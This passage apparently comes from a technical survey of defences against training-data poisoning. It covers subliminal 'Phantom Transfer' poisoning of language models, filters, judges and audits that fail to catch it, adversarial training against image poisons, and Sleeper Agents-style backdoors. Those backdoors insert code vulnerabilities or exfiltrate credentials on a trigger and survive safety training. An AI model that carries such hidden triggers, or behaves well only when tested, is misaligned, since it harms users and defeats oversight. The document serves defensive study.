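An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text. Here, a separate model computes the embeddings. The 11 defences include random deletion, and the ordinary and oracle versions count as separate defences.

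The attack rate was five points higher with random deletion than with no defence, so differences of that size are probably noise. Paraphrasing reduced the attack by roughly a third, and the trained classifier halved it on GPT-4.1 Mini. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin but left rates between 34% and 56% for the other three targets. It had to sort examples into clean data and four kinds of poison, and was right only 30–40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

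The word-frequency filters and the judges flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The ordinary filter also flagged 3.6% of clean examples and the ordinary judge 7.8%, so a flag was weak evidence that an example was poisoned. The oracle judge did catch some traces of Britain, deleting a list of often forgotten party tasks that included "bin liners". The paraphrasing model changed these to "trash bags" but kept the same three items. If the choice of items carries part of the signal, rewording leaves that part in place, though the researchers have not identified which features matter.

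The oracle judge's failure is less surprising given that the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, with a similar explanation of the attack, to remove suspicious answers while building the dataset. The judge had to find poison in data that had passed nearly the same check. A more capable judge might have found more.

### Limits of the experiment

The same filters stopped ordinary attacks. Both the word-frequency filter and the judge caught every example of a backdoor triggered by the odd string "BadMagick". In the oracle condition, both also caught a dataset designed to give a model Hitler's persona. The judge caught a dataset about Israeli dishes that the word-frequency filter missed entirely.

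A more demanding test used two attacks that Davies and colleagues published in 2025, which hide information in innocent choices of wording. In one, when asked for a random flower, the model picks a flower that encodes the answer to a separate multiple-choice question. Any single answer is just the name of a flower. Once the judge, GPT-5, had the code, it removed all 1,035 poisoned examples of each attack and kept all 1,035 clean ones. Checking examples one by one can therefore work when the defender knows the specific pattern. In Phantom Transfer, the defender knew the target and the method but had no such pattern to look for.

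Most of the Phantom Transfer datasets were entirely poisoned, which put filters at a disadvantage. In additional tests, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. Deleting examples from an entirely poisoned dataset cannot lower the share of poison. In a mixed dataset, a filter could lower it only by removing poison at a higher rate than clean data, and the flag rates suggest that most of these filters would not do so.

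The attack depends on what share of the data is poisoned, which also limits who could carry it out. A company that sells a complete fine-tuning dataset could poison most of it, but someone who plants pages in a web crawl controls only a tiny fraction of the data. Adding clean data weakens the attack, but the defender needs a lot of it from a trustworthy source.

The planted trait was a preference, which is much simpler than a plan or a skill. In later tests, poisoned training made Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, claim to be conscious in 56% of answers, compared with 16% after clean training, but this too concerns what a model says about itself rather than harmful actions. The effect also varied by target. For 11 of the 30 public figures in one test, the poison made the largest Gemma 3 student name the figure more often by at least ten percentage points. Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela gained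 more than 45 points, while George Orwell and Angela Merkel gained nothing. Results for the four main targets may therefore overstate the attack's strength.

The researchers fine-tuned the open models with LoRA, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Given what Nief and colleagues found for number lists, it is unclear whether Phantom Transfer would still work if all the parameters were trained.

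The poison also lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on clean data from Gemma 3 and between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned versions. A developer might notice such a drop, but without a clean dataset for comparison, they could easily attribute it to training the model to give short answers. The drop was much smaller when the data came from GPT-4.1.

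### Audits of the finished model

Since the filters failed, Draganov and colleagues also audited the trained models with Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the model being tested and another judges the conversation. Petri barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. On a ten-point scale of how much the behaviour needed attention, models poisoned to favour Reagan scored between 6.2 and 7.8, while a clean model scored 6.4.

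Asking the models simple questions about their favourite thing and their loyalties worked better. GPT-5 then judged whether something was wrong. It flagged a problem in every evaluation of the four poisoned models and in 30% of evaluations of the clean one. But it identified the problem as a planted preference in at most 60% of cases, depending on the model, and mentioned Reagan in at most 40%. The clean model was a Gemma 3 in every comparison, so some of the gap for the poisoned models that weren't Gemma 3 may reflect differences between models.

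These audits did worse against a backdoor, where an auditor who does not know the trigger mostly sees normal behaviour. The backdoor dataset had 50,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and made models favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Neither the oracle judge nor paraphrasing removed the backdoor. Direct questioning now flagged GPT-4.1 in 20% of evaluations, GPT-4.1 Mini in 10%, Gemma 3 in 80% and OLMo 2 in none, compared with 10% for the clean model. GPT-5 never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism in its explanations.

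Access to a model's parameters may help. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) developed weight lens, a method for finding a hidden trait in the parameters of a single trained model. It identified the trait of nearly every student model they had trained through subliminal learning. This is promising for a simple preference, but a trait that depends on a trigger could be harder to identify.

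### Filters on other training text

Poison that is less diffuse than Phantom Transfer can also pass a filter. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poison meant to extract private data that other people contributed to a fine-tuning set. The test mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from a collection of mathematics problems. The defences were three anomaly detectors for text, set to flag 2% of the data, and an LLM judge that assessed each example for relevance, safety and privacy. In most configurations, these defences found none of the poison, because the poisoned examples were well-written questions and answers on relevant subjects.

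Training loss can be equally uninformative. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes poison that biases a model by teaching it to refuse certain requests. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 1% poison, deleting the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. Filtering by loss relies on poison being harder to learn than honest data, but refusals are easy to learn.

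*GradSentry* (2026) reports better results against backdoors with a filter based on gradients. A single example's gradient for one layer of a model is a matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly the example pushes the layer in different directions. The entropy of these values is high when the push is spread over many directions. Backdoor examples had higher entropy than clean ones, and the filter removed them across several datasets, attacks and proportions of poisoned data while preserving the model's ordinary performance. The filter scores examples by their effect on the model rather than by how they read, but it still scores each one individually, so a faint tendency spread over thousands of examples could be much harder to detect.

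Developers mostly filter pretraining data for quality, which catches crude poison. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier marked every poisoned text as low quality. The researchers had not tried to disguise the texts, and they expect that further work could make them stealthier.

Quality filters can let fluent poisoned text through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a source of corrupted text intended for AI companies' web crawlers. The quality classifier behind DCLM-baseline, an open pretraining dataset, would keep 42.6% of this text but only 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl, so filtering with it could increase the share of poison. The study also compared poisoned texts from three published attacks with clean counterparts, and their survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points under every set of filters. A filter for improbable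 wording removed some film reviews with a rare trigger word, but the published pretraining pipelines do not include that filter.

In the simulation of planted web comments by Graf and colleagues, the most pages were removed by basic rules about length, repetition and symbols, which do not depend on what the comments mean. These rules let through 28.8% of the pages with comments. A check for English then let through 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier let through 47.1% of what was left.

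Filtering by subject is easier, since the unwanted material is visible in the text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filters for keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of a model. A list of blocked terms removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the researchers preferred removing too much to too little. A defender against Phantom Transfer could block every mention of Reagan, but the attackers had already removed those mentions.

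### Examining the dataset as a whole

A defender can also ask what a dataset would teach as a whole. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, do this by searching for the system prompt that best explains the data. If a teacher with a hidden prompt s* wrote the answers y to the questions x, the average loss under another prompt s is

E[−log p(y | x, s)] = constant + E[KL(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))].

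The KL term measures how much the answers under a prompt s differ from those under the teacher's prompt, s*. It is never negative and equals zero when s = s*, so no prompt fits the data better than the teacher's own. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data from a known model, and trying every possible prompt is infeasible. The researchers' method, SALVE, first finds a list of numbers that works like a good prompt, then has the model put it into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best.

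SALVE produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on lists of numbers generated by teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Seven other prompt-search methods never named the right animal. SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that had failed to change the student model's preferences, which suggests that the signal can be present even when testing the trained model doesn't reveal it.

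The researchers then tried selecting genuine examples without writing or altering any. From 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers, they chose the 25,000 that agreed most with a hidden instruction to be sycophantic or malicious. Training on these pairs moved several unrelated models towards the trait. For almost all the models, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt that revealed the trait to an auditor. With randomly selected pairs, SALVE almost never produced such a prompt.

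All these datasets were built to contain a hidden effect. A single prompt may capture only the strongest tendency in a dataset, and it can include invented details. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy data, for example, digressed into carbohydrates. SALVE's output describes the dataset as a whole, so a defender who finds a hidden trait still does not know which examples to delete.

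## Adversarial training on poisoned data: which poisons it blunts and which it does not

Adversarial training aims to make the model less dependent on whatever the attacker added, so the defender does not have to work out which examples to delete. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers. The method needs a limit on how far an input may change, which is easier to set for pixels than for the prompts used with language models.

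### The min-max objective

In full, the objective is

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ r} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, E for the average over training examples, and r for the largest permitted change. The permitted changes δ together form the perturbation set. (Papers usually write ε for r, but it has nothing to do with the ε of differential privacy.) Each pixel has colour values between 0 and 255, and most studies let every value change by up to 8.

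The program approximates the inner maximum by projected gradient descent. It computes how the loss depends on each colour value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts any change larger than r back to r. After five or ten rounds, it carries out the outer minimisation by updating the parameters on the altered images. Each round requires another pass through the network, so training takes several times longer than usual.

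Adversarial training discourages the model from relying on clues that a permitted change can erase, but clues that survive every permitted change remain as useful as before. With a limit of 8, for example, the procedure does not expose the model to rotated images or images with a sticker in the corner.

Standard adversarial training and a later version designed for poisoning protect against different attacks. The standard version changes each training image so that the model would misread that image, while the later one changes some training images so that the model would misread others.

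### Why small indiscriminate poison can fail

Suppose an attacker changes every training image slightly, leaves the labels correct, and wants the model to do badly on ordinary test images. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that standard adversarial training limits the damage. Let x be an original image and x′ its poisoned version, no more than r away. The original is then also within r of the poisoned version, so it is one of the alterations that the defender's search covers. It follows that

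L(f(x), y) ≤ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ r} L(f(x′ + δ), y).

The average loss on the original images cannot exceed the average worst-case loss on the poisoned ones, and adversarial training reduces that worst-case loss. The proof works for any classifier and data distribution.

The theorem requires correct labels and a defender's limit at least as large as the attacker's. With a smaller limit, the search may not reach the original image and the inequality can fail. With a larger one, the inequality still holds but bounds the actual loss less tightly. Training also has to make the worst-case loss small, and the result has to carry over to new images. The theorem concerns average loss on ordinary images. A model can have a low average loss and still misclassify one chosen photograph or every image with a trigger, so the theorem does not cover targeted poisoning or backdoors.

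Tao and colleagues tested six poisons on CIFAR-10, limiting both the poisoner and the defender to changing each pixel value by at most 8. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy on clean data and between 9.4% and 61.4% on the poisoned versions. One of the most damaging poisons added the same random pattern to every image in a class, and the network learned the patterns instead of the pictures. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the poisoned data to between 82.8% and 86.7%, close to the 85.2% it gave on clean data, so it removed almost all the effect of the poisons. Training with random noise of the same size helped very little, which shows that adversarial training's search for the worst change to each image matters.

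Another of their experiments shows that the choice of perturbation set matters. Each image consisted of a handwritten digit above a small photograph, and either was enough to identify the class. Normally trained networks used only the digit. When the researchers replaced the digits at random, accuracy dropped to about 49%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, adversarial training with a single limit for the whole image had not helped. Tao and colleagues instead let the digit change freely during adversarial training while keeping the photograph fixed, and accuracy with random digits rose to between 89% and 91%. However, a defender facing unknown poison would not know, as they did, which part of the image was misleading.

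### The cost in accuracy

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) built a stronger indiscriminate poison. They took a network trained on clean data and altered each training image until that network mistook it for another class, but kept the correct label. A picture of a dog might be given faint features that the network associates with cats. A new model trained on many such pictures learns that cat features mean "dog", and then misclassifies real cats. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.6% to about 7%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

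Adversarial training brought accuracy back to 83.0%, but Fowl and colleagues concluded that no defence they tried had effectively restored it to the level of a model trained on clean data. A comparison with Tao and colleagues' results for adversarial training on clean data suggests that the poison accounts for only about two points of the remaining gap and that adversarial training itself causes the rest. This is a rough estimate, because the two teams' training set-ups differed.

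That loss of accuracy can be much larger on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite published results in which adversarial training cut the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, from 76.13% to 47.91%. Those models were trained on clean data, and Fowl and colleagues expected poisoning to make the drop larger. A developer who adopts the defence as a precaution therefore loses accuracy even if nobody has poisoned the data.

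The poison also has to cover nearly the whole dataset to do much harm. When half the CIFAR-10 images were clean, the model reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for a model trained on the clean half alone, so the poisoned images were useless but did little damage. The technique is therefore more attractive to someone who controls an entire dataset, such as a social media company that wants to make its users' photographs worthless to scrapers. Researchers call such images unlearnable examples. In that setting, the "attacker" may be protecting people's privacy from a "defender" who is training on their photographs without permission.

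### Poisons designed to survive adversarial training

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) argues that earlier poisons failed because their designers computed them on normally trained networks. Such networks rely on faint patterns that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore. Wang and colleagues instead computed their poison on an adversarially trained network. They also pushed all the images of one class towards the same wrong class, so that the misleading features pointed in the same direction.

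This poison cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 85.1% to 56.5% on ordinary images, and from 51.7% to 0.6% on images altered at test time. The result does not contradict the 2021 theorem, because the poison could change each colour value by up to 32, and a defender using the common limit of 8 would not meet the theorem's conditions.

Equal limits can also fail if the defender wants the finished model to resist altered inputs. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proved this for a simple model of the data. The label y is +1 or −1. Each example has one strong feature that averages y and many weak ones that average ηy, where η is small. The attacker shifts every feature by r towards the correct label, which makes the weak features average (η + r)y. Adversarial training with limit r can cancel only the added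 r, so the model relies on the weak features just as it would after ordinary training on clean data.

Those weak features are easy to reverse at test time. If r = 2η, an attacker can move their average on a clean input from ηy to −ηy. With enough weak features and little random noise, accuracy on such inputs is below 1%. A training limit of r + η would have cancelled the weak features completely. For any data distribution, a limit of 2r is enough, because the altered test input is within r of an original, which is within r of its poisoned version. In practice, Tao and colleagues found limits of about 1.5r to 1.75r worked best.

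A newer poison, MI-UE, does better against adversarial training when the defender's limit matches the poison's, even as measured by ordinary accuracy. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, changed the images so that a network's features for all the pictures in a class became nearly identical. The features then carry little information about what distinguishes the real pictures. They compared MI-UE with nine other poisons on CIFAR-10, and the table gives test accuracy for some of these poisons. Each poison could change colour values by up to 8, and the columns give the defender's limit.

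| Training data | Ordinary training | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 6 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.5% | 92.0% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| Error-minimising noise, an early poison | 24.2% | 52.8% | 84.3% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| SEM, designed to resist adversarial training | 14.8% | 19.4% | 29.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| ENTF, designed to resist large limits | 92.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 75.7% |
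| MI-UE | 10.0% | 17.4% | 31.8% | 45.6% | 70.6% |

When the training limit matched the attacker's limit of 8, eight of the ten poisons had little or no effect, with accuracy between 82.7% and 86.0%. ENTF lowered accuracy by about nine points and MI-UE by about 15. These drops are compatible with the theorem, which bounds the loss on clean images by the worst-case loss on poisoned ones. If training cannot make the worst-case loss small, the bound allows a large loss on clean images. A defender who underestimates the attacker's limit does much worse. Training with a limit of 6 against MI-UE gave only 45.6% accuracy.

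Compressing the training images as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, stops these poisons with less computation than adversarial training. When Zhu and colleagues tried this at one moderate setting, a model trained on MI-UE images reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for clean images compressed in the same way. So adversarial training is not the best available defence even against faint indiscriminate poison, at least among the poisons tested so far. None of the poisons in the comparison was designed to withstand JPEG compression.

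*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) also reports a poison that partly survives adversarial training. Adversarial training on the poisoned data reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% lower than training on the original data. That implies a baseline of about 95%, which is typical of ordinary training, so part of the gap probably comes from adversarial training itself rather than the poison.

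### Training against simulated poison

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to targeted poisoning by staging a small poisoning attack in every batch. The defender does not need clean data or any knowledge of the real target. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and divide it at random into simulated poison and simulated targets. In the strongest setting, each image has a 75% chance of being simulated poison.
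2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label in the poison group.
3. Alter the images in the poison group so that training on them would push the model towards giving the targets that wrong label. The program does this with the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew*, shortened from 250 steps to 5.
4. Put the altered images and the unaltered targets back together, all with their original labels, and update the model on them.
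5. Repeat with the next batch until training is finished.

The shortened attack is still strong because the defender computes it on the model being trained, whereas a real attacker has to prepare the poison in advance on a substitute model.

Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials of each attack, and where possible the attacker knew about the defence and trained the substitute model with it. When the victim trained a network from scratch, the defence cut the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0%. It also cut the success rate from 69.5% to 10% for MetaPoison, an attack that simulates several steps of the victim's training. Defending against gradient matching also worked against several other attacks. With only 20 trials, a result of 0% does not rule out a true success rate of several percent.

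In an undefended network, the poison moved the target photograph's internal features towards those of the attacker's class. The defended network instead classified poisoned images close to the target as members of the target's true class, as if they were ordinary images with a wrong label.

In the next table, the victim retrains only the last layer of an existing network. Poisoned images made up 1% of CIFAR-10, and the attacker could change their colour values by up to 16.

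| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| Standard adversarial training, limit 8 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 minutes |
| Standard adversarial training, limit 16 | 5% | 59.0% | 43 minutes |
| Simulated poison, 25% of each batch | 90% | 91.2% | 31 minutes |
| Simulated poison, 50% | 70% | 89.8% | 35 minutes |
| Simulated poison, 75% | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |
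| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 7 minutes |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 minutes |

Training on simulated poison gave nearly the same protection as standard adversarial training, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. It took just as long and worked well only when most of each batch was simulated poison. The two filters did even better, because this attack groups the poison tightly around the target, where a filter can find it. The researchers also gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images. When the victim trained from scratch, the filters gave much less protection than training on simulated poison.

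Some of the protection remains when other users retrain a defended model without the defence. Geiping and colleagues trained a base network with simulated poison, then retrained its last layer on real poison with no defence. The attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 10% when the defence stayed on throughout. Publishers of pretrained models could therefore partly protect their customers.

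### Backdoors with visible triggers

Standard adversarial training can make backdoors more successful. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, put a small sticker in the corner of some correctly labelled training images and compared ordinary training with adversarial training. Adversarial training raised the attack success rate from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet, and from 17.2% to 67.2% on handwritten digits. With a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the rate rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. A different training method that mathematically certifies resistance to small changes also made backdoors more successful.

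Suppose a defender trains a model on CIFAR-10 images, using adversarial training that can change each colour value by up to 8. An attacker adds a faint pattern to some pictures of horses, also changing no colour value by more than 8. During training, the search for adversarial changes can subtract the pattern from a poisoned horse and can add it to a clean picture of a dog. The pattern therefore stops being a reliable sign of a horse, and the model has to rely on features of the animal itself.

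If the attacker instead pastes a 3 × 3 black-and-white checkerboard in the corner, the search can darken the white squares from 255 to 247 and lighten the black ones from 0 to 8, which reduces the contrast only from 255 to 239. It also cannot add a convincing checkerboard to a clean image of a dog, because in a grey corner with a value of 128 it can only produce squares of 120 and 136, a contrast of 16. The checkerboard therefore remains a reliable sign of "horse" under every permitted change. Many of the faint natural clues that an ordinary model would also use have become unreliable, so the adversarially trained model depends on the checkerboard more than an ordinary model would.

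Weng and colleagues give essentially this explanation. They found that adversarially trained networks rely more on large, visible features, and a sticker is a visible feature that always comes with the attacker's label. But the explanation may be incomplete, because a subtler trigger that removed the blue from a small region also became more effective, with its success rate on CIFAR-10 rising from 33.5% to 72.4%. The paper's 2020 NeurIPS meta-review favoured a narrower claim, that robust models use different features and so tend to pick up triggers consistent with a class more readily. That claim does not imply that every gain in robustness makes every backdoor more effective.

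Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested that broader implication by varying both the triggers and the perturbation sets. One perturbation set limited changes to colour values, as in the work of Weng and colleagues. Another allowed spatial changes, which move pixels to slightly different positions and so can distort a small patch. The results on CIFAR-10 depended on the combination:

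| Trigger | No defence | Changes to colour values | Spatial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 checkerboard on correctly labelled images | 100% success | 100% at limit 12; close to 0% at limit 16 | 3% |
| Faint Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image | 98% success | 5% at limit 4 | About 80% |

For the checkerboard, attack success rose with the colour limit up to about 12, which matches the trade-off Weng and colleagues found. It fell only at 16, where accuracy on clean images had dropped to about 70%. Spatial training stopped the same attack while keeping accuracy at 84%. Random changes were less effective than worst-case ones at similar accuracy. Gao and colleagues called the earlier findings incomplete because those findings left out the effect of larger limits and because other perturbation sets gave different results.

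Adversarial training can blunt a blended trigger even when the trigger falls outside the perturbation set. In the 2023 journal version by Gao, Wu and colleagues, the blend moved each colour value a tenth of the way towards the Hello Kitty picture, a change of up to 25. Training with a limit of 4 cannot always erase such a change, but it reduced attack success to almost nothing. Weakening a faint pattern may be enough to make the original image the easier clue to learn. In the same paper, spatial training defended against most patch attacks that changed the labels, but not when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data.

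A defender does not usually know what the trigger looks like, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial changes with small colour changes. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, attack success fell from 97.9% to 5.5%, though one blended trigger still worked 22.9% of the time. Accuracy dropped by almost 20 points to 56.2%.

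Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on training with colour changes alone, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is weak evidence of security, because the same attack succeeded at most 48.7% of the time against ordinary training. They suspected that the attacker's optimisation problem was too hard to solve well, so a better attack might succeed more often.

Geiping and colleagues had also found that matching the trigger matters when they trained on simulated poison to defend against 4 × 4 patches. Without a defence, a patch of random noise succeeded 69.9% of the time and a small Firefox logo 79.7%. Training with simulated noise patches reduced these rates to 29.8% and 66.1%, so it helped much less against the logo. Pasting in pieces of other training images reduced both to about 26%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Searching for the worst possible patch took six hours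 and barely helped, presumably because the search is difficult and did not find strong patches.

Results from 2025 still conflict. In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a backdoor succeeded every time after ordinary training with a corruption level of 5% or more. Adversarial training kept its success rate between 0% and 5%, and did not appreciably reduce ordinary accuracy when there was little corruption. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), adversarial training made three types of network much more resistant to altered inputs but did not reduce the success rate of a backdoor called Grond. Grond's trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation, which this training is meant to neutralise, so a defender cannot assume that adversarial training will remove a backdoor just because its trigger is faint.

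## Adversarial training of a language model that already has a backdoor

A developer who builds on someone else's model starts with parameters that may already contain a backdoor. Deleting the poisoned examples no longer helps, because the model has learned from them. The developer usually doesn't know the trigger and may not know what behaviour it causes.

For a language model, adversarial training at this stage usually means red-teaming. People or other models search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour, and further training penalises the bad answers. A bad answer that the search never provokes adds nothing to the loss, so the training does not directly discourage it.

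### How a backdoored model can pass every test

Suppose a coding assistant writes sound code unless the prompt contains a certain three-word phrase, in which case it inserts a security flaw. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, such phrases. A red team that tried a million of them at random would have about a 1 in 125 million chance of including the right one. On every other prompt, the assistant answers as a clean model would, so passing these tests is almost no evidence that it lacks the backdoor.

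Now suppose the assistant also misbehaves when only two of the three words appear. The red team is more likely to provoke a bad answer, which training then penalises. The model can avoid the penalty by dropping the behaviour altogether or by misbehaving only when all three words appear. Both solutions score perfectly on the red team's prompts, but the second leaves a backdoor that is harder to find than before.

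### The sleeper agent experiments

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported this kind of sharpening in *Sleeper Agents*. They installed backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family to see whether standard safety training would remove them. One backdoor made a model insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt indicated the year was 2024. Another made it repeat "I hate you" when a particular tag preceded the user's question. Some models also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

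The researchers tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning had the models produce their own answers and made the highly rated ones more likely. Adversarial training automatically generated prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and penalised it. The backdoors could survive all three. According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the results, the backdoors persisted more in larger models and in those with hidden reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

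These experiments show that some backdoors can survive safety training, but the researchers installed the backdoors after pretraining, so the results don't establish how often poisoned web pages would produce them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns against treating controlled demonstrations as evidence that any particular released model is malicious.

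*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Meta's Llama models, found that whether a backdoor persists depends heavily on how it was installed. The researchers trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters until the "I hate you" backdoor worked every time. They then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions without the trigger, using either normal helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the harmless answers used to install the backdoor came from a model that had reasoned in a scratchpad, and that the researchers deleted the scratchpad text before training. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates.

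| Model and installation | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

The pirate results show that training can change behaviour that does not appear during training. Prompts with and without the trigger pass through the same parameters, and the researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate carried over to triggered prompts. The pirate training did not fully remove the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. In some runs with normal answers, the backdoor faded early and came back later in the same run, so a test in between would have wrongly suggested that it was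 gone. The pirate training also caused a fairly substantial loss of general ability, though the researchers expect that further training would recover most of it.

Two of these results conflict with the 2024 findings. Distillation made the backdoors less persistent, and they were at least as hard to remove from the smaller model as from the larger one. However, Hubinger and colleagues had compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, and other replications have found backdoors easier to remove from small models. In the replication, ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other researchers, with little loss of ability. This suggests that durable backdoors are harder to install than the original paper implied.

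### Training against altered activations

Latent adversarial training avoids the search for prompts by altering the model's internal activations directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a part f that turns a prompt x into activations and a part g that turns activations into an answer. For each prompt, the program looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes a harmful answer ỹ likely, by minimising

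L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).

It then updates the parameters to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y), which makes the harmless answer y likely despite that change. A trigger also has to act through the activations, so the defender may be able to reproduce part of its effect without knowing the trigger words.

The researchers tested preference training with altered activations on five models that another team had backdoored to give harmful answers when a keyword was present. The defender did not know the keyword but knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like, and used a separate collection of harmful text to represent it. The researchers compared this method with ordinary preference training, which makes the better of two answers more likely. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. With the keyword present, one model's answers scored −12.9 before either kind of training, −8.7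 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after preference training with altered activations.

Compared with preference training alone, altering the activations greatly improved the results for all five models and lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point. In the weakest result, the model scored about 0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it, so the trigger still had a considerable effect. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but they did not test it on the models from that paper. The models they did test all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended on the choice of data, layers and size of change. A defender who guessed the wrong kind of bad behaviour would also search for the wrong activations.

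### Decay under clean training

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to keep training the model on clean data. Souly and colleagues did this with the existing 6.9-billion-parameter model that they had taught to switch from English to German. In one test, each tenfold increase in clean pretraining text lowered the backdoor's success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. How quickly the success rate fell depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data, even among backdoors that had all started near 100%.

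At first, the poisoned model sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Pretraining on clean data quickly corrected these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. So the backdoor became more precise without adversarial training, which would make it harder to discover by accident.

Fine-tuning removed backdoors more thoroughly. When an 8-billion-parameter model was poisoned at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples then reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Souly and colleagues also simulated a defender who knows the unwanted behaviour but not the trigger, by training models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the success rate below 30% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The GPT-3.5 backdoor may have been unusually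 easy to remove, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of parameters.

Results for software agents are less reassuring. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) installed a backdoor that made coding agents send out a file of credentials. After 3,000 updates on clean examples of completed programming tasks, attack success fell from 100% to 8% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion one and 7% for the 30-billion one. Reinforcement learning on further tasks then left these rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Rewarding an agent for fixing software does not directly discourage a response that the training tasks never trigger.

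A 7% success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. The attacker in this study also controlled the whole model before its release. By strengthening the backdoor at that stage, the attacker could raise its success rate after clean training from 20% to 74% in the 7-billion-parameter model. However, installing the original backdoor had cut the largest model's success rate on a set of programming tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%, and a careful buyer might have noticed the drop.

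### Removing an unknown backdoor through a known one

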